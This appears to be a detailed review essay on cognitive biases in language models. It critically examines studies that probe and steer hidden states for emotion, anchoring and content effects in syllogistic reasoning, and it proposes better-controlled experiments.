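If an instruction to be afraid worked by putting a model into the same internal state as a direct change to its hidden states does, the two should affect decisions in similar ways. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried both on the same tasks, mainly with Qwen3-4B reasoning before it answered. In one task, the model chooses between a sure amount S and a probability p of winning G. The difference in expected value is

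ΔEV = pG − S

For a sure $5 against a 10% chance of $100, ΔEV is $5 in favour of the gamble. Tak and colleagues then fitted the curve

P(gamble) = σ(τ × ΔEV + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, τ measures how strongly the choice depends on expected value, and b is a general lean towards or away from gambling. Without any emotion, the model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble near ΔEV = 0.

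Telling the model to feel fear, even mild fear, almost eliminated gambling at every value tested. Steering towards fear also made the model more cautious, but it still gambled more as the odds improved, as frightened people do. In a second task, the model could accept or reject bets with equal chances of a gain and a loss. Prompted fear made it reject every bet, which made it impossible to calculate how much more heavily it weighed losses than gains. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. Steering towards sadness had the same effect on the model, while prompted sadness slightly increased its aversion.

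The models' written reasoning suggests why. In Tak and colleagues' example, the prompted model works out that the gamble is worth more, then declines it "since the user wants me to show fear". The steered model's reasoning itself sounds frightened. They call the prompted model's reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the steered model's "emotional thinking". The prompted model is plainly following an instruction, but the steered model's reasoning doesn't establish that it was in anything like a state of fear. Steering could simply have made frightened language more likely, and that language could then have influenced the choice. Steering also had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting.

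An instruction can change more inside a model than intended. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) studied a model's choice between a stock market fund and US Treasury bonds. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many separate features. Telling the model to be risk-averse made it more cautious, as did steering the relevant features. Steering allowed a more gradual change, while the instruction also activated unrelated concepts. A direction extracted from instructions may therefore capture much more than the bias named in them.

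In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) avoided this by extracting directions from stories. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The directions responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. For example, they responded differently when only the dose changed in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain.

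These directions also affected the model's own choices. Sofroniew and colleagues showed it pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, asked which it preferred, and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77% of comparisons with an activity that had previously scored the same. Steering towards "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

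Steering with a direction learned from characters' emotions changed the model's own preferences, which suggests that the direction is more than knowledge about characters. This matters because a model might be able to predict anchoring without being anchored, as a psychologist can. The steering was strong, with a vector half as long as a typical hidden state, so the result may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The same method works in much smaller models, although *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports side effects such as Chinese words appearing in a multilingual model's output.

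This doesn't make the emotion directions a cognitive bias. There is no norm for which activity the model should prefer, so a changed preference isn't an error. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activations from one token to the next, although the model can still use emotion representations from earlier in the text.

### What the probes detected

Huang and colleagues studied the biases more directly, looking for four families of them in the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They first used ordinary questions to measure triggered bias in the answers of these models and GPT-4o mini. In opinion surveys, for example, the three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. Telling the models to avoid bias greatly reduced this tendency. On questions of judgement, however, similar advice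 lowered the share of answers that matched the unbiased control by 4.4 percentage points.

One of their examples shows how their first probe, which was over 99% accurate, came to detect an extra instruction instead of a bias. In both the "biased" and the "neutral" prompt, a supply chain manager who has just read about another company's failure estimates the chance that a project will fail. The other company's failure is the trigger, but the probe could not use it to tell the prompts apart because it appears in both. The only difference is that the neutral prompt begins with an instruction to think carefully and stick to objective facts.

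Huang and colleagues noticed the problem. The probe was almost perfect even at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and at layer 40 it scored 100% on all 30 very different judgement biases, so they redesigned the prompts.

In the new version, each prompt contains one of the two opposing guidance passages, which are the same length. The new probes were 97.8% accurate, averaged over families and models.

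| Family | What the questions measure | What the guidance discusses | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 30 biases, including anchoring | Whether similar past cases predict the future | 99.8% |
| Information processing | Whether order affects a choice between two chatbot answers | Whether easily recalled events are more common | 98.2% |
| Social | Whether the model guesses from stereotypes | Whether demographic details are useful cues | 93.9% |
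| Response | Whether the model favours the first option | Whether the first option deserves more attention | 99.2% |

The probes no longer detect whether an instruction is present, but they can still detect which instruction it is. Huang and colleagues tested them on new questions with the same guidance passages, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the passages would still have scored well. The second row makes this explanation especially plausible, because the probe was 98.2% accurate even though advice about vivid events has little to do with the order of two chatbot answers.

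The accuracy was also suspiciously uniform across layers. The percentages in the table are averages over all 80 layers. Llama's average for judgement was 99.82%, so no layer can have scored below about 85%, even if the other 79 were perfect. High accuracy in the earliest layers had made Huang and colleagues distrust the first probe. For response biases, the probe's score for separating the two conditions also fell to 0.52 once Llama began to answer, where 0.5 is chance.

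A fairer test would train the probe on one wording of the guidance and test it on others. It should also include passages that recommend or warn against something unrelated to bias, such as trusting a weather forecast. If the probe sorted those passages equally well, it would have learned the difference between advice to rely on something and advice not to.

### Steering with a random direction

Huang and colleagues next computed a direction from the same prompts and subtracted it from the hidden states at various strengths. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. They report that Llama's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point.

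Those two results were measured at different steering strengths. Llama's large reductions in bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, but its benchmark tests used 0.1, which lowered its bias score by only 0.05 to 0.09. Qwen's benchmark tests used a strength of 2.2 for steering against judgement biases, and its benchmark scores fell by 19 points on average.

In an earlier trial, low bias scores came from a damaged model. Strengths of 3 to 8 removed all measured bias, but accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, had already fallen to zero at a strength of 1. (The damage depends on the layer and the model, since Qwen later kept an accuracy of 60% at a strength of 2.2.)

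The most informative results are in the appendix, where Huang and colleagues repeated the steering with 100 random directions of the same length. The table gives the average change in the bias score at a steering strength of 1.5.

| Family | Model | Learned direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Judgement | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 |
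| Information processing | Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 |
| Social | Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 |
| Response | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 |

Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, and more in three of the eight cases. None of the differences was statistically significant. Directions perpendicular to the learned ones also did about as well. Huang and colleagues put the overall advantage of the learned directions at 1.6% and call it systematic, which is hard to reconcile with the three cases where random directions did better. With only 50 questions per family, a small real advantage could have gone unnoticed, but a direction that encoded the bias should have a large one.

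They also used directions from one family against the biases of another. The bias score fell by 0.14 within a family and 0.13 across families, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). In the main text, they suggest that the directions capture something common to many biases. In the appendix, they give a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score. The results with random directions support the second explanation. Those results also mean that this experiment can't show whether the model keeps different biases separate, because even a direction unrelated to bias would have appeared to work on all of them.

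The comparison between Llama and Qwen is no more revealing. The cosine between their directions averaged 0.01, which Huang and colleagues interpret as evidence that each model encodes bias in its own way. But the first number in one model's hidden state doesn't correspond to the first number in the other's. Suppose two toy models have hidden states of two numbers and are identical except that the second stores those numbers in reverse order. A bias direction of (4, 0) in the first becomes (0, 4) in the second. The cosine between them is zero, although the models work in the same way. Researchers would need to align the coordinates of Llama and Qwen before the cosine could be evidence that they encode bias differently.

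Huang and colleagues also report that bias fell along similar curves in the two models as steering grew stronger, with a correlation of 0.62. They take this as a sign of shared functional organisation. However, if any large disturbance lowers the score, the curves would fall together even if the models shared nothing else.

### Instruction and trigger in the same model

Huang and colleagues measured triggered bias in answers and instructed bias in hidden states, but they didn't compare the two in the hidden states of one model. The steering experiment may have come close to this comparison, depending on which questions it used. The appendix describes scoring answers to triggers, such as a mention that similar items sell for $800, but the table of prompts indicates that the steering experiment used the guidance passages. If the questions contained only triggers, the experiment tested whether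 a direction derived from instructions reduces triggered bias. Even then, the result would be inconclusive because random directions also worked.

The researchers already had most of what they needed for a direct comparison. The judgement questions come in pairs, one with a trigger and one without. They could run Llama on these pairs without guidance to get a triggered direction, then compare it with the instructed one.

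Liu and colleagues applied directions derived from instructions to questions that contained real cues, such as an expert's endorsement, and the answers shifted as intended. Their index doesn't include versions of the questions without the cue, so this shift doesn't show that the model relied more on the expert. Tak and colleagues compared instructed fear with steered fear, but compared neither with the hidden states that a frightening but irrelevant detail would produce.

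The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues is a better model for the experiment. They took directions from one kind of text and checked that very different prompts activated them before steering with them. For anchoring, researchers could extract a direction from prompts that recommend relying on any available figure, then measure whether an unexplained 87% moves the hidden states along it. If the movement also predicted how far each estimate shifted, and removing the direction reduced the shift more than removing a random one did, the instruction and the trigger would share at least part of a mechanism.

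## Tracing anchoring through the network

Two research groups have followed an anchor's effect through the layers of a model without instructing it to be biased. What their findings mean for the representational analogy depends on which theory of human anchoring is right.

### Why people anchor

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes a later version of Tversky and Kahneman's theory of insufficient adjustment, in which people consider values further and further from the anchor until one seems plausible enough. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, know that the answer is lower, and stop at the first temperature that seems acceptable. People therefore end up near the top of the range they find plausible when the anchor is high, and near the bottom when it is low. But as Mussweiler, Englich and Strack point out in *Anchoring effect*, anchors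 that already seem plausible also affect estimates, even though people have no reason to adjust from them.

Mussweiler and Strack's own theory is selective accessibility. When people compare the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with a high anchor, they look for facts that would fit that height, such as how tall the columns are. Those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) found that an anchor's influence depends on whether the facts it brings to mind apply to the later question.

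The simpler idea of numerical priming is that a number someone has just seen comes to mind more easily, whatever it referred to. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, people who had copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates of how many students at a university would get cancer than people who had copied words did. But a question about the Gate's height affects estimates of its width less than estimates of its height, which shouldn't happen if only the number matters. Anchoring can also last for a week, even though people see countless other numbers in that time. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* likewise predicts that purely numerical effects fade sooner than those that depend on meaning.

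In 2012, Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor changes only the number people use to express their impression of a thing, not the impression itself. They called this scale distortion. For example, 1,000 pounds sounds heavier to someone who has just considered a small weight, so they give a smaller number when estimating a giraffe's weight, even though they imagine the same giraffe. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against this theory. Anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, and the value considered just before the estimate had little or no effect.

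More than one theory of anchoring may be right. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites work suggesting that people adjust from anchors they come up with themselves, while anchors from other people work more through selective accessibility. People may also take a number as a hint from whoever asked the question, unless the number is plainly arbitrary.

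Each theory predicts something different inside a model.

| Theory | What should happen inside the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | An early estimate lies near the anchor, and later steps move it away but stop too soon | No intermediate estimate is closer to the anchor than the answer is |
| Selective accessibility | The model encodes the object differently, for example as a taller Gate | The encoding of the object stays the same |
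| Numerical priming | The number itself becomes a likelier answer, whatever the question | The effect shrinks when the question changes from height to width |
| Scale distortion | The encoding of the object stays the same, and only its conversion into a number changes | Answers on a different scale shift as well |

### An index of anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 new questions with help from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Sixty follow the classic two-step design, in which the model being tested first says whether, for instance, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. The other forty begin with an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

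For the two-step questions, they used an index from research on people:

A = |(M_high − M_low) / (anchor_high − anchor_low)|

M_high and M_low are the median answers after the high and the low anchor. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians differ by as much as the anchors. Suppose the anchors for a question are 15 and 49 days, and the median answers are 22 and 34 days. The medians differ by 12 and the anchors by 34, so the index is 0.35.

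Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual human value at about 0.4 to 0.6, but some well-known human results are lower. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 25% after an anchor of 10 and 45% after an anchor of 65, which gives 20/55, or 0.36. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which experienced judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer when the prosecutor demanded 34 months rather than 12, which also gives about 0.36.

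| Model | Index | Anchored on two-step questions | Anchored by unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that most models anchor at least as much as people do. Six of their eleven models, a narrow majority, reached an index of 0.4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fell below the usual human range, though GPT-4o came close to the 0.36 of the wheel experiment. These comparisons are rough because the index depends on the questions and on how far apart the anchors are. The formula also ignores the sign, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchors still gets a positive index.

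Unrelated numbers influenced the larger models much less than the two-step questions did (last column). This fits selective accessibility better than numerical priming, since a number from a slot machine doesn't bring to mind facts about pelicans. In the smallest models, the pattern was reversed. However, the two columns use different criteria. A two-step question counted as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For unrelated numbers, the answer had to change significantly and by more than 20% on average, in either direction. If a model's estimate of a pelican's weight fell from 7 kg to 5 kg after it saw the number 114, this could therefore count as anchoring even though the estimate moved away from 114.

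### Ten questions in Llama

Huang, Bie and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions where it had shown anchoring, six of them two-step and four with unrelated numbers. They used a version of activation patching that starts from a damaged prompt. They first ran the intact question, including the anchor, and saved the model's hidden states. They then added random noise to tokens such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Finally, they restored one saved state at a time and measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those of the intact run.

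Restoring the anchor, the word "higher" or the word "lower" had a noticeable effect in the early layers and almost none after the middle layers. The subject of the final question mattered at least as much as the anchor, while the model's own "higher" or "lower" answer to the first question hardly mattered. Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining tokens into meaningful units.

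The experiment doesn't quite show that. Once attention has copied information from the anchor to later tokens, restoring the anchor's own hidden state can't change much. An effect that fades by the middle layers may therefore show only that the copying is finished. The number could still be distorting the estimate at the final token, where the answer forms, but Huang, Bie and colleagues averaged that token with others instead of tracking it separately.

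The intact run also contained the anchor, and there was no run without an anchor for comparison. The method therefore measures how much a token contributes to the answer, whether or not the token biases it. The subject of the question scores highly because the model needs it to make an estimate.

### Following the connections

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, had a proper control. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers, including the correct one and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor. In the control prompt, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after its developers had tuned it to follow instructions. To keep a preference for particular letters or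 positions from affecting the results, they varied the order of the options. (*Anchored Answers*, despite its title, is about that positional preference in GPT-2 and not about numerical anchors: *Anchored Answers* (2025) traces it inside the model.)

All four models shifted towards both low and high anchors on average. The tuned Qwen model shifted most, by 14% of the range of options for low anchors and 20% for high ones. The tuned Llama model shifted by 6% for low anchors and 2% for high ones.

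To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number to represent it. They used the difference between two of the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = score(correct option) − score(anchor option)

Suppose m is 3 in the control prompt and 1.5 with the anchor. This drop of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the anchor option relative to the correct one by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The average drop ranged from 0.12 in the untuned Llama model with low anchors to 7.1 in the tuned Qwen model with high anchors.

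They then treated each model as a network of connections between its attention heads, which are the separate units of an attention step, and its token-by-token blocks. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the fall in m and ranked the connections. A set of top-ranked connections is called a circuit. To test one, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the anchored run. The circuit's faithfulness is

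f = (m_circuit − m_anchored) / (m_control − m_anchored)

In the example above, if keeping the circuit at its control values gives an m of 2.7, then f is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the two prompts.

The best method scored between 0.915 and 0.971, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets of connections. These scores are averages over circuits of every size, up to the whole network, so they don't mean that a small circuit recovers over 91% of the effect. With only the top 5% of connections, faithfulness ranged from 0.41 to 1.07, depending on the model and the anchor (values above 1 mean the circuit overshot the full effect). Random sets of the same size recovered none of the effect. Ranking whole components instead of connections worked less well, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from a few "biased" units.

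The effects of low and high anchors depended on much the same parts of each model. Layer contributions to the two effects correlated above 0.99, and about two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same. Circuits found with one kind of anchor also worked for the other, though less consistently when the circuits were small. In the tuned Qwen model, for example, the 5% circuit found with low anchors recovered only 46% of the effect of high anchors.

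In Llama, the important connections started mostly in early layers and became much rarer after the middle, whereas in Qwen they started mostly in middle to late layers. Tuning left this broad pattern in place but changed which connections mattered most. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the untuned Qwen model recovered 92% of the gap. When Owusu and colleagues tested the tuned model's top 5% in the untuned model, those connections recovered only 29%. The two sets shared almost two thirds of their connections, so overlap is a poor guide to whether two sets have the same function.

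### An estimate or a matching number?

These circuits could simply be matching the anchor to an option, because each anchor was also one of the options. A model that has just read "49" may favour an option that contains "49" without changing its estimate. This would lower m and, because the anchors lie at opposite ends of the range, move the average answer in the direction anchoring predicts. The same connections could match both low and high anchors.

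Matching can't be the whole explanation. Owusu and colleagues tested the questions with fewer options, and when there were only two, the tuned Qwen model moved away from both anchors on average. Favouring the number it had just read should have moved it towards them.

A better test would leave the anchor out of the answer options. If the correct answer were 27 and the high anchor were 49, researchers could offer 45 but not 49. If the anchor still made 45 more likely, the model would be doing more than matching identical numbers. Researchers could also replace the slot machine with a relevant source, such as an expert's estimate. If the same circuit carried that number too, its general function would be to let numbers in the prompt influence the answer, and only the failure to ignore irrelevant numbers would be a bias.

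The measure also works better in some models than in others. With high anchors, the correlation across questions between the fall in m and the shift in the average answer was 0.75 for the untuned Llama model, but only 0.18 for the tuned one. In the tuned model, then, a faithful circuit explains a change in scores that is only weakly related to how far the model's answers moved.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) offers some evidence about matching from six small models that could give any whole percentage from 0 to 100. The questions were variants of the one about African countries in the United Nations, such as what share of members are French-speaking. After a high anchor, Llama-2-7B's probability-weighted average answer was within six points of the anchor in all ten variants. With an anchor of 65, it ranged from 61.5% to 65.8%, whether the question was about South America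 or the European Union. Unlike people who saw a 65 on the wheel, the model seems to have largely repeated the number, as numerical priming would predict. After low anchors, however, its answers were mostly far above the anchor, so repetition doesn't fully explain them.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer, by removing and restoring parts of the prompt in every combination. This method, called attribution, doesn't measure hidden states. The results often didn't match the shift in answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the estimate in all ten variants but lowered the anchor's average contribution in eight. This can happen because the average runs over all 101 possible answers. If an anchor makes high percentages more likely and low ones less likely by the same factor, its contributions cancel out, even if the estimate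 moves a lot.

### Confidence, warnings and reasoning

Confidence seems to affect anchoring in models. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier behavioural study by Owusu and Feldman, also from 2026, in which confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Anchoring therefore doesn't result simply from lacking the right answer.

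This could follow from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the anchor adds 2 to the score of one. If the options started level, the probability of the anchored option rises from 50% to 88%. If the other option started 6 ahead, it rises from 0.2% to only 1.8%. The anchor changes the score equally in both cases, but the probability changes much less when the model is already confident in the other option. To find out whether confidence weakens anchoring itself, researchers would have to check whether the change in scores also shrinks as confidence rises.

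In the sentencing study, the prosecutor's demand influenced experienced judges and law students to a similar degree. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, explicit warnings don't reduce anchoring in people either. So if expertise greatly reduced the internal effect in a model, that would count against the representational analogy.

Huang, Bie and colleagues had equally little success with some of their attempts to reduce anchoring in models. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully left the share of anchored two-step questions unchanged at 38.3%, and in Qwen2.5-7B the share rose slightly. Anchoring on the two-step questions fell when they told the model to set its own criteria, as if it had no reference value, and to reason briefly before answering again. The share halved to 19.0% in Llama and fell from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. But on the questions with unrelated numbers, the same instructions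 raised the share from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen.

Warnings had more effect in simulated price negotiations. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models haggle over items from an online marketplace, 322 times in each condition. In some conditions, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the outcome for the buyer as

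u = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_target)

where p is the agreed price, p_target is what the buyer hopes to pay and p_max is the most it should accept. The score is 1 at the target price and 0 at the maximum. In one example, the buyer of an apartment had a target of $1,530, which gives a maximum of $2,244 under the formula that Takenami and colleagues used. When the seller opened at $2,550, they settled on $2,150, a score of 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, they settled on $2,450, a score of −0.29.

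The table shows the average drop in the buyer's score when the seller opened high, for buyers who knew about the tactic and buyers who didn't. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ are listed below the ordinary models that Takenami and colleagues compared them with.

| Buyer | Fall without a warning | Fall with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
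| QwQ-32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Reasoning alone helped QwQ but not o1, and both benefited from a warning. This pattern seems to differ from human anchoring. However, an opening price gives the buyer some information about what the seller will accept, which the number on a wheel of fortune does not, and a warning that the seller is using a tactic is a good reason to discount that price. The seller's instructions may also have made it hold out for more throughout the negotiation. The buyer's losses could therefore come partly from reasonable inference or weak bargaining. Takenami and colleagues didn't study what happened inside the models.

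### Which theory fits

Numerical priming explains most of these results with the fewest assumptions. Numbers from slot machines shift models' answers, and Llama-2-7B often came close to repeating a high anchor. But Owusu and colleagues' design could hardly have detected selective accessibility, because they never asked the models to compare anything with the anchor. In Mussweiler and Strack's theory, that comparison brings the relevant facts to mind.

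Huang, Bie and colleagues did ask for comparisons, and they suggest that selective accessibility may be a partial analogy for anchoring in models. Their patching results show that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" matter, which several of the theories would predict, but they don't show that the anchor changed how the model encoded the fjords or the pelican. Researchers could look for such a change by training a probe to read the heights of buildings from hidden states, using prompts without anchors. If a high anchor then raised the probe's reading for the Brandenburg Gate, and patching in that change also raised the model's estimate, that would be good evidence for selective accessibility.

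There is even less evidence on the other two theories. Neither patching study read out intermediate estimates, so neither could show whether a model starts near the anchor and adjusts too little. An early effect doesn't rule this out, because adjustment starts from the anchor. Testing scale distortion would require asking for the same judgement on different scales, for example in metres and then in words from "very low" to "very high".

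The difference between Llama and Qwen makes it harder to claim that they share one mechanism. Within each model, low and high anchors affect nearly the same layers, so each plausibly uses a single mechanism. But the two families produce the same kind of answer with different patterns of layers. Depth might not matter, since two models could carry out the same steps at different layers. In that case, though, finding the effect in Llama's early layers is no evidence that it resembles a quick, automatic process in people. If depth does matter, Llama and Qwen anchor in different ways, and at most one of them can anchor as people do.

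A behavioural test could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could ask both models to compare the Brandenburg Gate's height with an anchor and then estimate either its height or its width. If anchoring were weaker for width than for height in Qwen but not in Llama, the two models would need different explanations, and only Qwen would have behaved as people do.

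## Content effects: validity and plausibility in hidden states

A content effect involves both whether an argument is valid and whether a statement is true, and researchers can ask a model about each separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this with ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their study, revised and published in 2026, is the most direct test of a representational bias.

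### Four kinds of syllogism

The dataset contains 1,280 syllogisms built from all 64 possible pairs of premise forms and ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have a plausible conclusion, here meaning a true one, and about 42% are valid. The test set was 30% of the syllogisms. The table gives an example of each combination of validity and plausibility, with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it had to answer immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

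| Argument | Example | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 98.67% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.50% | 86.67% |
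| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.04% | 100% |

The content-effect score averages two gaps in accuracy A:

CE = ½ × [(A_valid,plausible − A_valid,implausible) + (A_invalid,implausible − A_invalid,plausible)]

For the immediate answers, that gives ½ × [(1.000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = 0.348. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means the answers follow plausibility alone. All ten models had positive scores when they answered immediately, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B.

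Plausibility affected how often Qwen2.5-32B classified arguments as valid much more than it affected the model's accuracy. With valid and invalid arguments weighted equally, the model classified 66% of plausible arguments as valid, but only 31% of implausible ones. Its accuracy was 84% on plausible arguments and 79% on implausible ones.

### Two directions that overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed both directions as differences between mean hidden states at the last token before the answer. They sorted the prompts by the model's own answers, not the correct ones. For plausibility, the prompts were single statements such as "All evergreens are pines".

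Each direction controlled the answers to its own question. Adding the validity vector when the model was about to answer "invalid", or subtracting it when the model was about to answer "valid", reversed nearly every answer in late layers but hardly any in early layers.

The overlap between the validity and plausibility directions (a cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B) isn't simply due to both questions having two possible answers. The control question about broader categories also had two answers and used the same ten sets of terms, but its direction hardly overlapped with the validity direction. A second control question, whether a request was harmful or harmless, gave a cosine of −0.12 to −0.17.

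Neither control involves judging whether something is correct. Calling an argument valid and calling a statement true are both such judgements, so a general direction for correctness could produce the overlap. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to detect the truth of simple statements could also work on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. A control question about whether a sum is right or a sentence is grammatical would help show whether the confusion is specific to validity and plausibility or broader.

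A cosine of about 0.6 is high for directions from two different tasks. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) extracted directions for a single contrast using different prompt wordings, and their cosine was only 0.37. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that truth directions vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions. The plausibility direction comes from prompts that ask about truth, so a model judging validity may encode the truth of the conclusion somewhere else, or not at all. Researchers could check this by measuring how far a believable conclusion moves the hidden state along the plausibility direction when the question is about validity.

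### Does the overlap cause the bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that it does. The first is a regression across 57 combinations of model and prompt. A higher cosine went with a higher content-effect score (coefficient 0.557, p = 0.017), with a rise of 0.1 in the cosine corresponding to about 0.06 in the score. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01, and the 57 points come from only ten models.

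Sorting the arguments by the model's own answers could also produce such a link. The reported accuracies imply that, on the test questions, 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore reflects some plausibility as well as validity, and more of it in a more biased model. So the bias could raise the cosine, rather than the reverse.

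Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured this kind of contamination in restaurant reviews. He trained probes to detect opinions about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting only the opinion of the food then moved the service score in Qwen2.5-7B by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service, even in probes about as accurate as the best one.

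The second kind of evidence comes from steering across tasks. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector reversed judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector reversed judgements of plausibility. Reversal rates exceeded 75% for at least one layer in nine of the ten models and reached about 50% in the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

These reversals add less evidence than they seem to, because many of them should be expected if the two directions overlap this much and the validity vector controls the answers. At a cosine of 0.6, a plausibility vector as long as the validity vector moves the average "invalid" state 60% of the way to the average "valid" state along the validity direction, which is past the midpoint. The plausibility vector is also as long as the whole gap between "true" and "false" statements, and an ordinary believable conclusion might move the hidden state much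 less.

The third kind of evidence is an intervention to reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the validity prompts, subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden states while the model judged validity. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content-effect score from 0.348 to 0.072, meaning that the model's errors depended much less on plausibility. Accuracy barely changed, from 81.62% to 82.21%.

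This vector contains every average difference between the two tasks, including prompt length and question wording, so the intervention's success doesn't show that the overlap was responsible. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose the layer by how well the intervention worked there, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is.

In Qwen3-14B, the same method lowered the score from 0.213 to 0.043 and reportedly raised accuracy from 86.54% to 96.70%. The 96.70% figure is doubtful, so the ten-point gain needs confirmation. The main results table gives the same figure for this model with a chain of thought, while the appendix gives 98.47% for that condition. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. The main table also gives a chain-of-thought accuracy of 99.90% on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions. The other percentages imply that the test set had 102 of these,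 so a single mistake in one run would have lowered accuracy to 99.02%.

### Other attempts to steer the bias away

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They took their steering direction from the difference between hidden states that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut their content-effect score from 44 to 6.

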